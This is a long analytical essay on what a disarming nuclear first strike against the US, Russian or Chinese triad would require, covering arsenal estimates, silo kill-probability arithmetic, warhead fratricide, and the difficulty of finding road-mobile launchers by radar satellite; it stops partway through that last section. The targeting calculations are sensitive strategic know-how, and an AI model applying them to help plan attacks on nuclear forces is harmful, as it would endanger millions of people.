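# What a disarming first strike against a full nuclear triad would require

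## What would a disarming first strike have to achieve?

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cold War strategists also called it a splendid first strike. It is the most ambitious form of counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. A more modest counterforce attack might aim only to reduce the number of weapons the victim can fire back, but a disarming strike has to prevent all or nearly all retaliation.

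A disarming first strike would have to remove the opponent's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence between the large nuclear powers depends on this capability. A government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain from attacking first, and one confident that its own weapons would survive has no need to fire them early for fear of losing them. Both kinds of restraint weaken if a disarming strike starts to look feasible, even if nobody tries one. Analysts now dispute whether a large lead in artificial intelligence could make it feasible. The answer depends on what an attacker would have to do, and against which forces.

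### Why states base their weapons in several ways

The United States, Russia and China each have a triad, meaning nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, each called a leg. The land leg can include missiles in silos, which are reinforced underground launch tubes, and missiles on road-mobile transporter erector launchers (TELs), which are large trucks that carry, raise and launch a ballistic missile. The sea leg consists of nuclear-powered submarines that carry long-range nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBNs). The air leg consists of bombers.

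Each basing method protects weapons differently. Anyone with satellite imagery can locate a silo, so its missile relies on the silo's concrete and steel, or on being launched before the attacking warheads arrive. A mobile launcher is a lightly armoured truck that relies on the attacker not knowing where it is. A submarine at sea is far harder to locate, but losing one means losing many warheads, and it is harder to get orders to than a silo. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off on warning and, unlike ballistic missiles, turn back if the warning proves false.

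The case for a triad follows from these differences. More accurate missiles endanger silos but not submarines on patrol, and a breakthrough in submarine detection would not make silos any more vulnerable. An attacker needs a separate method for defeating each leg, and all three methods have to work on the same day.

Countries also expand and modernise their nuclear forces for reasons other than survival. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) work at the Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation whose annual estimates are the standard public source on nuclear arsenals. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, they attribute China's new silos partly to the wish to protect its retaliatory force against a first strike, and partly to US missile defences and the desire for higher readiness and national prestige. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, they likewise list parity with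 the United States and prestige among Russia's reasons for modernising. The existence of a triad therefore does not prove that every leg would survive an attack.

### The forces an attacker would face

The table gives the Federation's latest estimates. The US figures come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The silo and road-mobile totals for Russia and China are sums over the missile types that the same researchers list in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

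| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | about 1,770 | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Missile silos | 450 (400 loaded) | 126 | 343 (many not yet loaded) |
| Road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines, total | 14 | 13 | 6 |
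| Missile submarines usually at sea | 8 to 10 | no estimate; about 11 are out of maintenance | one, with gaps |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | about 60 | about 60 | about 20 |

The United States has no road-mobile launchers, though a congressional commission urged it in 2023 to consider them, so its land leg consists entirely of fixed targets. The Russian figure of 11 submarines excludes those in maintenance, but some of the 11 will be in harbour on any given day. China's air leg is limited in both numbers and range. Kristensen and colleagues can identify only one Chinese air force unit with a nuclear mission, and its H-6N bombers lack the intercontinental reach of the American and Russian aircraft.

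An attacker would face roughly 520 targets in the United States, 400 in Russia and 500 in China, counting silos, intercontinental road-mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. China has more of these targets than Russia despite having about a seventh as many warheads, but many of its silos may be empty. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new desert fields, whereas Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who cannot tell loaded silos from empty ones has to target both.

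The table also omits shorter-range weapons. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead some 4,000 kilometres, and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* assumes that about a third of them have a nuclear mission. Russia has nearly 1,800 warheads for shorter-range systems and normally stores these warheads away from their launchers. Whether an attacker must destroy these weapons too depends on whom it wants to protect. The DF-26 can reach Guam and India but not the US mainland. An American president who wanted to protect allies and overseas bases from retaliation would therefore face a considerably longer target list than one who wanted to protect only the 48 contiguous states.

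### From Wohlstetter's hurdles to the attacker's tasks

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, the RAND Corporation strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a country with bombs and bombers could retaliate against a nuclear attack only if its force cleared all six of the hurdles he listed. Many Western officials in the 1950s had assumed that retaliation would be more or less automatic. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, year after year, and it must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. Its weapons must have enough range to reach enemy territory, and they must then penetrate the enemy's active defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

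Wohlstetter wrote as an adviser to the side that might be attacked. For an attacker, his hurdles are points where retaliation might fail, and against a modern triad they give the attacker seven tasks.

1. Destroy the silos. China's stand about three kilometres apart in the new fields, far enough that a planner would assign at least one warhead to each.
2. Find the road-mobile launchers and hit them before they move. A launcher that drives off after the last observation may be outside the area that the warhead destroys.
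3. Track every missile submarine at sea, all at the same time, and sink each one before it can fire. Boats in harbour are easier targets.
4. Catch the bombers on the ground, before their crews can take off or scatter to other airfields.
5. Forestall launch on warning, which means the firing of missiles after the victim detects an attack and before the attacking warheads land. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, ready to launch within minutes.
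6. Cut the links of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. Russia has prepared for this: *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists three missiles that carry no warhead and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes.
7. Intercept what remains. The weapons that survive and can still be launched are the residual force, and missile and air defences are the last chance to stop them.

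Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are separate forces, so destroying one does not remove the others. Cutting command links and intercepting missiles could make up for failures against these forces, because a submarine that never receives an order may never fire, and a warhead destroyed by an interceptor does no damage. Timing also matters. The first explosion, or the first missile that a satellite detects, gives the victim tactical warning, the knowledge that an attack is under way, and every weapon not yet destroyed can then move or launch.

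In Wohlstetter's scheme, a weapon must clear every hurdle to retaliate, which favours the attacker. But the victim has hundreds of weapons of several types, and it retaliates if enough of them get through. How many are enough depends on the standard of success.

### Three standards of success

People who disagree about disarming strikes often have different outcomes in mind. The strictest standard is that no warhead lands on the attacker's territory. A looser one allows a few, such as up to ten. The loosest requires only that the damage be no more than the attacker's leader would accept.

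Even if only one submarine survives, what the attacker must do depends heavily on how many warheads its leader would accept landing. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* puts the usual load at four warheads each, or 64 in total. If an attacker destroyed every other deployed Russian strategic warhead, it would eliminate more than 96 percent of them, but 64 warheads of about 100 kilotons would remain, each more than six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. If no warhead may land, the attacker must sink the submarine before it fires or intercept all 64. If ten may land, it must sink the submarine before the third missile launches or intercept at least 54 warheads. If the leader would accept a hundred, the attacker can lose track of one Borei, but not two.

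Russia could increase this load, because each missile can carry up to six warheads, or 96 per boat. The lower figure reflects the limits of New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. Russia has said it will keep to those limits for now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that adding the extra warheads across the submarine force could take months.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that an Ohio-class submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, so a single American boat would exceed even a fairly generous limit. A Chinese Type 094 carries 12 missiles, with one warhead apiece in the current estimates, so the attacker would have to stop only two to meet the ten-warhead standard. Counting warheads somewhat understates the Chinese boat's destructive power, however, because *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* credits each warhead with 425 kilotons. Blast radius grows roughly with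 the cube root of the yield, so the area a warhead devastates grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. By that rule, the 12 Chinese warheads could devastate about half the area that the 64 Russian ones could, although there are only about a fifth as many of them.

Percentages can mislead in the same way. Destroying 99 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads would be a remarkable military achievement, but it would leave about 18 warheads. Whether such an attack succeeded would depend on the definition of success.

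The loosest standard is also the hardest to define, because an arsenal doesn't show what losses a leader would accept. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara judged that the Soviet Union would be deterred if it stood to lose between a fifth and a third of its population and at least half of its industry. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. The difference between those two thresholds amounts to many submarines' worth of warheads. The threshold can also change with circumstances. A leader at peace compares the expected retaliation with continued peace, but one who has become convinced that the enemy is about to strike compares it with the damage from a full enemy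 attack, and may then accept losses that would have been unthinkable a month before.

American officials confronted this problem during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The US war plan called for one enormous attack on military and urban targets across the communist bloc. In September Carl Kaysen of the National Security Council staff, who had worked on the matter with Henry Rowen of the Pentagon, sent General Maxwell Taylor a study of an alternative. It examined a surprise attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites by a few dozen bombers flying low to avoid radar. The Soviet long-range force was then small and badly protected. A US intelligence estimate that month put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at only 10 to 25.

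Kaysen thought that such an attack had a fair chance of substantial success, but he could not promise complete success. The study allowed for some surviving Soviet weapons, and even a handful could have killed millions of people in American cities. The Soviet Union also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles and aircraft within reach of Western Europe. The episode suggests how demanding the strictest standard is, because American planners had to allow for surviving weapons even though the United States had overwhelming superiority in 1961 and the Soviet Union had nothing like today's hundreds of silos and mobile launchers.

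### Peacetime and dispersed postures

The same arsenal can be easier or harder to destroy depending on its posture when the attack comes. In a peacetime posture, states keep much of their force in garrisons, harbours and storage, because constant readiness wears out crews and equipment and raises the risk of accidents. They would move to a dispersed posture in a crisis, after receiving strategic warning, or signs that an opponent is preparing an attack. They would then send submarines to sea, move mobile launchers into the field, load bombers and spread them over more airfields.

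The United States always keeps a large part of its missile submarine force at sea, where it is hard to attack. Of the eight to ten submarines at sea, Kristensen and colleagues believe that four or five are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, while another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. The bombers are much more exposed. About 60 aircraft with nuclear missions share three home bases and normally carry no nuclear weapons. Since 2019 their crews have practised dispersing to smaller airfields, some of them in Canada, to increase the number of places an attacker would have to hit. Dispersal helps less if the attacker has enough long-range weapons to strike many airfields at once, or if it can find the aircraft before they can take off.

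Russia arms its silo and submarine missiles in peacetime and stores its bomber weapons separately. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count about 2,100 warheads on high alert worldwide, a total that includes American, Russian, British and French warheads but no Chinese ones.

The difference between peacetime and a crisis is largest for China. It stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, at regional depots and in a central hardened facility in the Qinling mountains. Its 132 road-mobile intercontinental launchers belong to about a dozen brigades, so in peacetime an attacker might find many of them at about a dozen garrisons. In a crisis they would disperse into as many as 132 separate targets. The submarine force would change even more. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four of China's six missile submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at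 a shipyard in the north, so none was at sea that day.

Analysts describe six alert stages through which China's forces would pass, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. Kristensen and colleagues expect an attack to follow a period of rising tension, perhaps a conventional war, in which China would have time to put warheads on its missiles. They also argue that even if no missiles were on alert, an attacker could not prevent China from retaliating with at least some weapons, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas.

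That conclusion is more convincing for a dispersed force than for one in its peacetime state. A launcher in a tunnel cannot retaliate without a warhead, and the warheads are stored at fewer sites, from which special units would have to bring them to the missile brigades by road or rail. An attacker who struck in peacetime could target the depots and transport routes instead of hunting for every launcher. Such an attack might still fail, because hardened storage inside a mountain is a difficult target and Kristensen and colleagues suspect that China keeps some units at higher readiness. But "impossible" is a judgement about a problem they have not modelled in detail.

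Dispersal also has drawbacks for the defender. China's leadership has long been reluctant to hand nuclear warheads to the armed services, and each submarine that sails with armed missiles takes a dozen of those missiles out of its immediate control. The Type 094 is also noisy by American and Russian standards, and Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track these submarines as if each were armed and on patrol. Kristensen and colleagues therefore expect China to keep them in protected waters near its coast during a conflict. Even the submarines' newest missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

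## Can every missile silo be destroyed?

Unless it is launched before the attack arrives, a missile in a silo survives only if no warhead explodes close enough to wreck it. An attacker can estimate the chance of survival with a short formula that analysts have used since the Cold War.

The formula starts from the silo's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can withstand, usually given in pounds per square inch (psi). A common assumption for a modern silo is 3,000 psi, about 200 times normal atmospheric pressure. The lethal radius is the distance within which a given warhead produces at least that pressure. It grows with the cube root of the warhead's yield and shrinks as the silo gets harder. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall.

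### The kill-probability formula

Suppose that warheads scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in every direction. Half then land more than one CEP away, a sixteenth land more than two CEPs away, and about one in 65,000 lands more than four away. A warhead destroys the silo if it works and lands within the lethal radius, so the kill probability of a single warhead is

p = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²))

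and the kill probability of n warheads aimed at the same silo is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Accuracy matters much more than explosive yield here. Halving the CEP doubles the ratio inside the brackets, which would otherwise require eight times the yield.

In a hypothetical attack on 300 silos, each warhead has a lethal radius of 180 metres and a reliability of 0.85. At a CEP of 90 metres, each warhead has a kill probability of about 0.80, and two per silo leave about 12 silos intact. Halving the CEP to 45 metres raises the kill probability only to 0.85 and leaves about 7 silos. Even perfect accuracy would leave those 7, because both warheads aimed at them malfunctioned.

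| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Silos left, CEP 90 m | Chance that none is left | Silos left, CEP 45 m | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 12 | almost nil | 7 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.5 | 8% | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.15 | 86% |

The number of silos left is an average over many hypothetical attacks. An attacker who will accept no retaliation needs every silo destroyed, which is much harder to achieve than a low average. With three accurate warheads per silo, one silo survives on average, but at least one survives in almost two-thirds of attacks.

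### The accuracy revolution

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press brought this arithmetic back into public debate after the Cold War with *The End of MAD?* (2006). The paper modelled an American nuclear attack on Russia's long-range forces and concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. According to a summary quoted by Mother Jones (2006), no Russian weapon survived in the model, even when American weapons were assumed to be much less accurate and reliable than they probably were.

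That result of zero survivors depended on surprise. In an exchange of letters about the article, Sauer, Wirtz and colleagues quoted its caveat that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, objected in *Open to question* (2006) that about half of Russia's land-based missiles would soon be road-mobile and would have a good chance of surviving if Russia operated them properly. His objection did not undermine the silo calculation, which is the part of the argument that has held up best.

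*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) compares the best American missiles of 1985 and 2017 against a silo built to withstand 3,000 psi of blast pressure. A warhead on the land-based Minuteman III had about a 54 percent chance of destroying the silo in 1985 and about a 74 percent chance in 2017. For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent with the W88, the larger of the two main American submarine warheads. The chances rose because missiles had better inertial sensors and could correct their course by sighting stars, and because submarines could fix their own position precisely before firing.

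The Minuteman's reported CEP fell from 183 metres in 1985 to 120 metres in 2017. A lethal radius of about 233 metres, combined with the 80 percent reliability that Lieber and Press use as a baseline, yields both of their Minuteman figures. Of every 100 warheads fired in 1985, about 20 would have malfunctioned and 26 would have worked but missed. In 2017, 20 would still have malfunctioned, but only about 6 would have missed. Almost none of the working W88 warheads would have missed by then.

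The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which Lieber and Press based on the article, gives a modern submarine warhead about a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, instead of 80 percent. The difference probably comes from the assumed reliability, since they argue that modern missiles are more than 90 percent reliable. Two warheads per silo would leave 8 of 200 silos intact at a kill probability of 80 percent, but only 2 at 90 percent. Two Minuteman warheads per silo in 1985 would have left 42.

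Measuring a missile's reliability precisely takes many flight tests. Podvig noted that 14 of the first 15 flight tests of Russia's Topol-M had succeeded, which he called a remarkable record for a new missile. But that record is statistically compatible with a true reliability anywhere from about 68 percent to nearly 100 percent. The range is narrower for mature missiles, which have longer test records, but an attacker planning for near-certainty needs enough tests to tell whether the figure is 85 or 95 percent.

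### Better fuzes and replacement missiles

Two further improvements raise the kill probability without reducing the CEP. One is a new fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. The W76, the smaller and more numerous American submarine warhead, used to explode at a height set before launch. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude during the descent and calculates whether it will land short or long. If the warhead is falling short, the fuze delays the explosion so that the warhead travels farther, and if it is going long, the fuze detonates it earlier and higher. This turns many near misses along the line of flight into hits, but the fuze cannot correct a sideways error.

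Lieber and Press estimate that this closes about half of the gap in effectiveness between the W76 and the W88. In 2016 the United States reportedly had 768 W76s and 384 W88s, so making the W76 effective against silos tripled the number of submarine warheads suited to the task. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, also estimate that the missile force's killing power roughly tripled. The American government publicly described the W76 programme as maintenance, but Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* cites a Pentagon budget document that described the fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". FAS's *Small Fuze Big Effect* quotes a 1997 Energy Department plan that had already stated the fuze's purpose as making better use of the missile's accuracy.

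The other improvement is rapid retargeting. If a missile fails while its engines are burning, its owner can detect the failure and assign its targets to a reserve missile. The United States installed equipment for retargeting within minutes at its land-based launch centres in the 1990s and on its submarines in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans include using it to replace failed missiles.

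If 10 of the 15 percentage points of unreliability in the invented attack come from failures during the engine burn, replacing those missiles once would raise each warhead's kill probability at a CEP of 45 metres from 0.85 to about 0.935. The number of silos left would fall from 7 to about 1. The attacker would need some 60 extra warheads, far fewer than the 300 needed to send a third to every silo. In Lieber and Press's model, either two W88s per silo with retargeting or three without it destroy all 200 silos. Two W76s per silo with the new fuze destroy all but one.

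These results are averages rounded to the nearest whole silo. If each of three warheads has a 90 percent chance of success, an average of 0.2 silos out of 200 survive, which means that roughly one attack in five or six leaves at least one silo intact. Retargeting also takes time, so the replacement warheads arrive later than the rest, and a silo that survives the first wave can launch before they arrive. Faster computing could help more directly with retargeting than with any other part of a silo attack, because the attacker has to spot hundreds of possible failures and reassign targets within minutes, but it can't shorten the replacement warheads' flight time.

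### Can warheads get in each other's way?

Sending more warheads has not always worked, because one explosion can disable the next warhead to arrive, an effect analysts call fratricide. The explosion's radiation, heat and pressure can destroy or deflect a nearby warhead, so planners must leave at least three to five seconds between arrivals. A ground burst also throws up debris, which solidifies after six to eight seconds and forms a cloud that takes about 20 minutes to settle. A warhead entering that cloud at high speed would probably hit several particles, any one of which could destroy it.

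The attacker therefore had only a few seconds to land all its warheads on one silo. Two could arrive in that window, but a third or fourth would add little. If the first warhead missed, the dust it raised protected the silo from later ones. A surviving silo could still fire while the attacker waited for the air to clear, because a missile rises slowly at first and can pass through debris that would wreck an incoming warhead.

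Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely solved the problem of dust from one warhead's explosion shielding a silo from the next warhead. A warhead that malfunctions usually does not explode near the target, so it raises no dust there, and one that hits has already destroyed the silo. Dust therefore protects a silo only when a warhead explodes nearby but misses, which modern warheads rarely do.

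The argument is persuasive for warheads aimed at the same silo, but less so for those aimed at neighbouring silos. Dust from a hit may also drift. A four-second gap corresponds to about 10 kilometres between incoming warheads, whereas the silos in China's new fields are about three kilometres apart. Careful timing could probably solve this, but hundreds of warheads would have to arrive on a single schedule, including those on retargeted missiles.

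Lieber and Press concluded from these developments that accuracy has negated hardening and that better sensors have made concealment much harder. In *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019) disputed the claim about concealment, arguing that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. In their view, Lieber and Press assumed from American successes against Soviet submarines in the Cold War that further progress in listening and data processing would bring more such successes, regardless of physical limits. A proper assessment would begin with the greatest distance at which an enemy can hear an American submarine, but the article never estimated that distance.

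Lieber and Press did limit the scope of their claim, writing that arsenals around the world are not becoming equally vulnerable and that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost. This concedes much of what matters against a full triad, since the United States is such a country. The Czech scholar Jan Ludvik, who was more sympathetic to their argument, reached a similar conclusion in *Article Review 88* (2017). He accepted the argument about hardening but thought the evidence could show only how vulnerable submarines once were and might become. Neither the concession nor Ludvik's doubt about submarines makes silos less vulnerable.

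### Errors that affect the whole salvo

A more serious problem with the silo calculation is that its formula assumes each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but real missiles share designs, components, software and maintenance crews. No country has ever fired anything like the salvo this attack would need. Tests involve one missile or a few at a time, and the crews know the date in advance.

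Suppose that in the invented attack, with a CEP of 45 metres and two warheads per silo, there is a 90 percent chance that the missiles are 89 percent reliable and a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw cuts their reliability to 50 percent. The average reliability is still 85 percent, but about 4 silos would survive without the flaw and 75 with it. Extra warheads of the same type would not fix this. Four per silo would leave an average of less than one silo if failures were independent, but about 19 if the flaw were present. Mixing missile types would help, since a flaw in one is less likely to affect another.

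Guidance errors can work in the same way. American test flights mostly cross the Pacific, but land-based missiles fired at Russia or China would take a polar route. If an unnoticed error, for instance in the gravity data, shifted all the impacts by 180 metres, more than half of the warheads would miss, even with a scatter of only 45 metres. More than 100 of the 300 silos would survive an attack with two warheads each. An error that large may be unlikely after decades of satellite measurement, but the attacker could learn its actual size only by attacking.

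Lieber and Press acknowledge that their figures come from a model. Real results would also depend on the attacking forces' skill, the quality of their intelligence and whether the victim launches on warning. They present the figures mainly as evidence of a trend. The figures are strong evidence of that trend, because a shared flaw would have ruined an attack in 1985 too, and the 1985 attack would have failed even without one. They are much weaker evidence that a leader could count on a particular attack succeeding.

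### Lower-yield attacks and their casualties

Greater accuracy might also reduce the number of people an attack kills. To crush a silo, a large warhead must explode so low that its fireball sucks up debris, which then falls as radioactive fallout over a wide area. A small warhead can explode high enough to avoid this and still destroy the silo if it is close enough to the target.

Lieber and Press calculate that a weapon can destroy a 3,000 psi target, such as a silo, without much fallout only if its yield is at most 0.35 kilotons. The limit for a 1,000 psi mobile missile shelter is 50 kilotons. A 0.3-kiloton bomb would need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres to be highly effective against hard targets. They think the guided B61-12 bomb can probably achieve that accuracy.

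Lieber and Press compared two attacks on five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea, using Defense Department software that predicts fallout. Both attacks had a more than 95 percent chance of destroying each site. Ten W88 warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton B61 bombs would cause a number of deaths comparable to that of a conventional operation, as long as the sites were outside cities. Lieber and Press advise scepticism about the precise results because winds change, but the difference in deaths is too large for changes in the weather to eliminate.

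The method does not transfer easily to a triad. At four bombs per site, 300 silos would take 1,200 bombs, and aircraft would have to carry them deep into defended territory and release them over hundreds of silos almost at once. Ballistic missiles could deliver warheads faster, but Lieber and Press knew of no intercontinental missile with a CEP as small as 50 metres. For now, an attack on hundreds of silos would mean hundreds of large ground bursts and their fallout, and a leader who ordered it could hardly expect the enemy to show restraint with its surviving weapons.

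Ludvik suggests that precise conventional weapons could also destroy silos. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, are more doubtful. The largest American conventional bomb explodes with the force of about 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with roughly 300 tons for the smallest nuclear setting. The conventional bomb must hit the silo directly, but jamming, air defences and bad weather can reduce its accuracy in war. They argue that if a strike must destroy every target, the larger destructive radius of a nuclear weapon provides a margin for error that conventional weapons lack.

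### What China's new silos demand of an attacker

China's roughly 320 new silos are useful even if they cannot withstand a modern warhead, because each one adds a target, whether or not it holds a missile. The table uses Lieber and Press's more favourable figure, a 90 percent kill probability per warhead, and assumes that warheads fail independently. The last column compares the warheads required with the roughly 1,770 that the United States keeps on missiles or at bomber bases.

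| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left | Share of US deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 3.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 960 | 0.3 | 73% | 54% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 0.03 | 97% | 72% |

If each silo held one single-warhead missile, two warheads per silo would usually be enough for a leader willing to be hit by ten warheads in retaliation. A leader unwilling to be hit by any might want four per silo, which would use nearly three-quarters of the deployed arsenal before any warheads were assigned to mobile launchers, ports or airfields. Even two per silo would require 640 warheads, about as many as seven Ohio-class submarines carry at their average load, and only four or five of those submarines are normally on hard alert.

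The United States would also have to hold back some warheads for Russia. Targeting Russia's 126 silos along with all 343 of China's would take 938 warheads at two per silo, or 1,407 at three per silo. Retargeting would reduce these numbers, and the United States could load more warheads from its reserve stockpile over time, but China could dig more silos.

In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) discuss what the United States needs in order to absorb an attack and then destroy hundreds of hardened military sites. They have come to worry about this burden, and warn that planning only against such sites while both rivals expand will require a large arsenal and probably bring on a three-way arms race. They would rather the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, so that a smaller force would be enough to deter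 attack.

China does not have enough warheads to aim two at each of the 450 American silos. That would take 900, and China's entire stockpile is about 620. Russia could supply 900 from its deployed strategic warheads, but that would use up half of them.

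## Can road-mobile launchers be found and hit before they move?

Unlike a silo, a road-mobile launcher is easy to destroy once found, because a nuclear explosion three kilometres away can wreck the truck. After launchers leave their peacetime garrisons, the attacker must detect each vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, send its position to the people who control the weapons, and get a weapon there before the launcher has driven out of the blast's range.

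### How delay enlarges the target

Suppose that the last sighting of a launcher is some minutes old when the warhead explodes. If the launcher could have gone in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the delay, so

area to be hit = π × (speed × delay)²

Doubling the delay between detecting a launcher and the warhead's arrival quadruples the area the launcher could be in. The table is based on a hypothetical launcher that drives at 40 km/h and a warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres.

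| Delay | Radius of circle | Area | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 or 2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 44 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 km² | 178 |

The last column divides one area by the other, so it is a minimum. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, and a reasonable allowance for overlap would raise the 11 to about 17.

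The delay includes the weapon's flight. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin assumes a flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away. If recognising a launcher and passing on its position took another 30 minutes, the attacker in the invented example would need about 96 warheads per launcher. Cutting those 30 minutes to one would reduce the number to 11. That saving is probably the best case for AI in this part of the attack. Cutting the last minute as well would save only one more warhead, because the missile would still take 14 minutes to arrive.

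Shorter flights are possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could make a first strike feasible. The essay puts the flight time at under 10 minutes for missiles fired from near the defender's coast or for weapons based in orbit. With a total delay of 10 minutes, the attacker would need about five warheads per launcher. To reach the table's top row, the attacker would need weapons that are already close by or that can accept a new aim point in flight.

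Trucks this heavy mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area to cover. Li, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied the launcher of the DF-31, then China's new intercontinental missile. He estimated from photographs that the loaded vehicle is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes, close to the legal limits for ordinary Chinese roads. China then had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of territory. A 100-kiloton warhead, with a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres, covers nearly 6 kilometres of road. For a 14-minute delay, Li arrived at these numbers of warheads per launcher:

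| Launcher's speed | Average road network | Very dense road network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The speed limit on the lowest grade of standard road in hilly country is 20 kilometres an hour. Mountains help to hide a launcher, but they also slow it down, so an attacker needs far fewer warheads to destroy it.

Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers, and concluded that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were, even if each required 80 warheads. China now has 132. Destroying them with eight warheads each would take 1,056 warheads. Aiming two more at each new silo would take another 640, for a total of 1,696, nearly all of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. At 16 each, the launchers alone would take 2,112. Larger warheads would reduce the number needed. By the cube-root rule,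 the 455-kiloton W88 has about 1.7 times the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead, so four W88s would cover about the same area as 11 of the smaller warheads. But at four per launcher, the 384 W88s reported in 2016 would be enough for only 96 launchers.

### What radar satellites can detect

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, which satellite cameras cannot. The satellite sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The method works best on stationary objects, though Pimpale reports that better signal processing now lets even commercial satellites image a moving truck. The gap between passes is a bigger limitation. Pimpale puts it at about 30 minutes for a given region, long enough for a launcher to drive 20 kilometres. A crew that knows the timetable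 can also stay under cover during each pass and move in between.

A satellite in a much higher orbit can watch one part of the Earth continuously, but in less detail. Small Wars Journal (2025) gives a resolution of about 20 metres for China's Ludi Tance-4, the first radar satellite in geostationary orbit. A launcher as long as the DF-31's would fill roughly one pixel. That may be enough to show that something large is there, but hardly enough to distinguish a launcher from a timber lorry. Americans also worry about such surveillance. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' own mobile missile launchers would survive.

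Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. Filtering out echoes from the stationary ground leaves only the moving vehicles. Li modelled a planned American constellation of 21 satellites with this radar, each able to observe a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next took over. The United States cancelled the programme in 2008, but the gaps that Li found would affect any successor.

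Buildings and trees along a road can hide a truck from radar satellites. If the truck is beside a row of three-storey buildings, the satellite must be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to detect it. Above 70 degrees, the radar can't detect the truck because the ground beneath the satellite reflects too strongly. Li estimated the chance of detecting a truck on such a road at less than one in four. Tall trees on both sides would reduce it almost to zero.

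A truck also disappears from the display when it turns to drive at right angles to the radar beam, because it then has no speed towards or away from the satellite. Li calculated that a truck travelling at 20 km/h would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and cover 200 to 560 metres in that time. If this happens at a busy junction, an operator can't tell which reappearing vehicle is the launcher.

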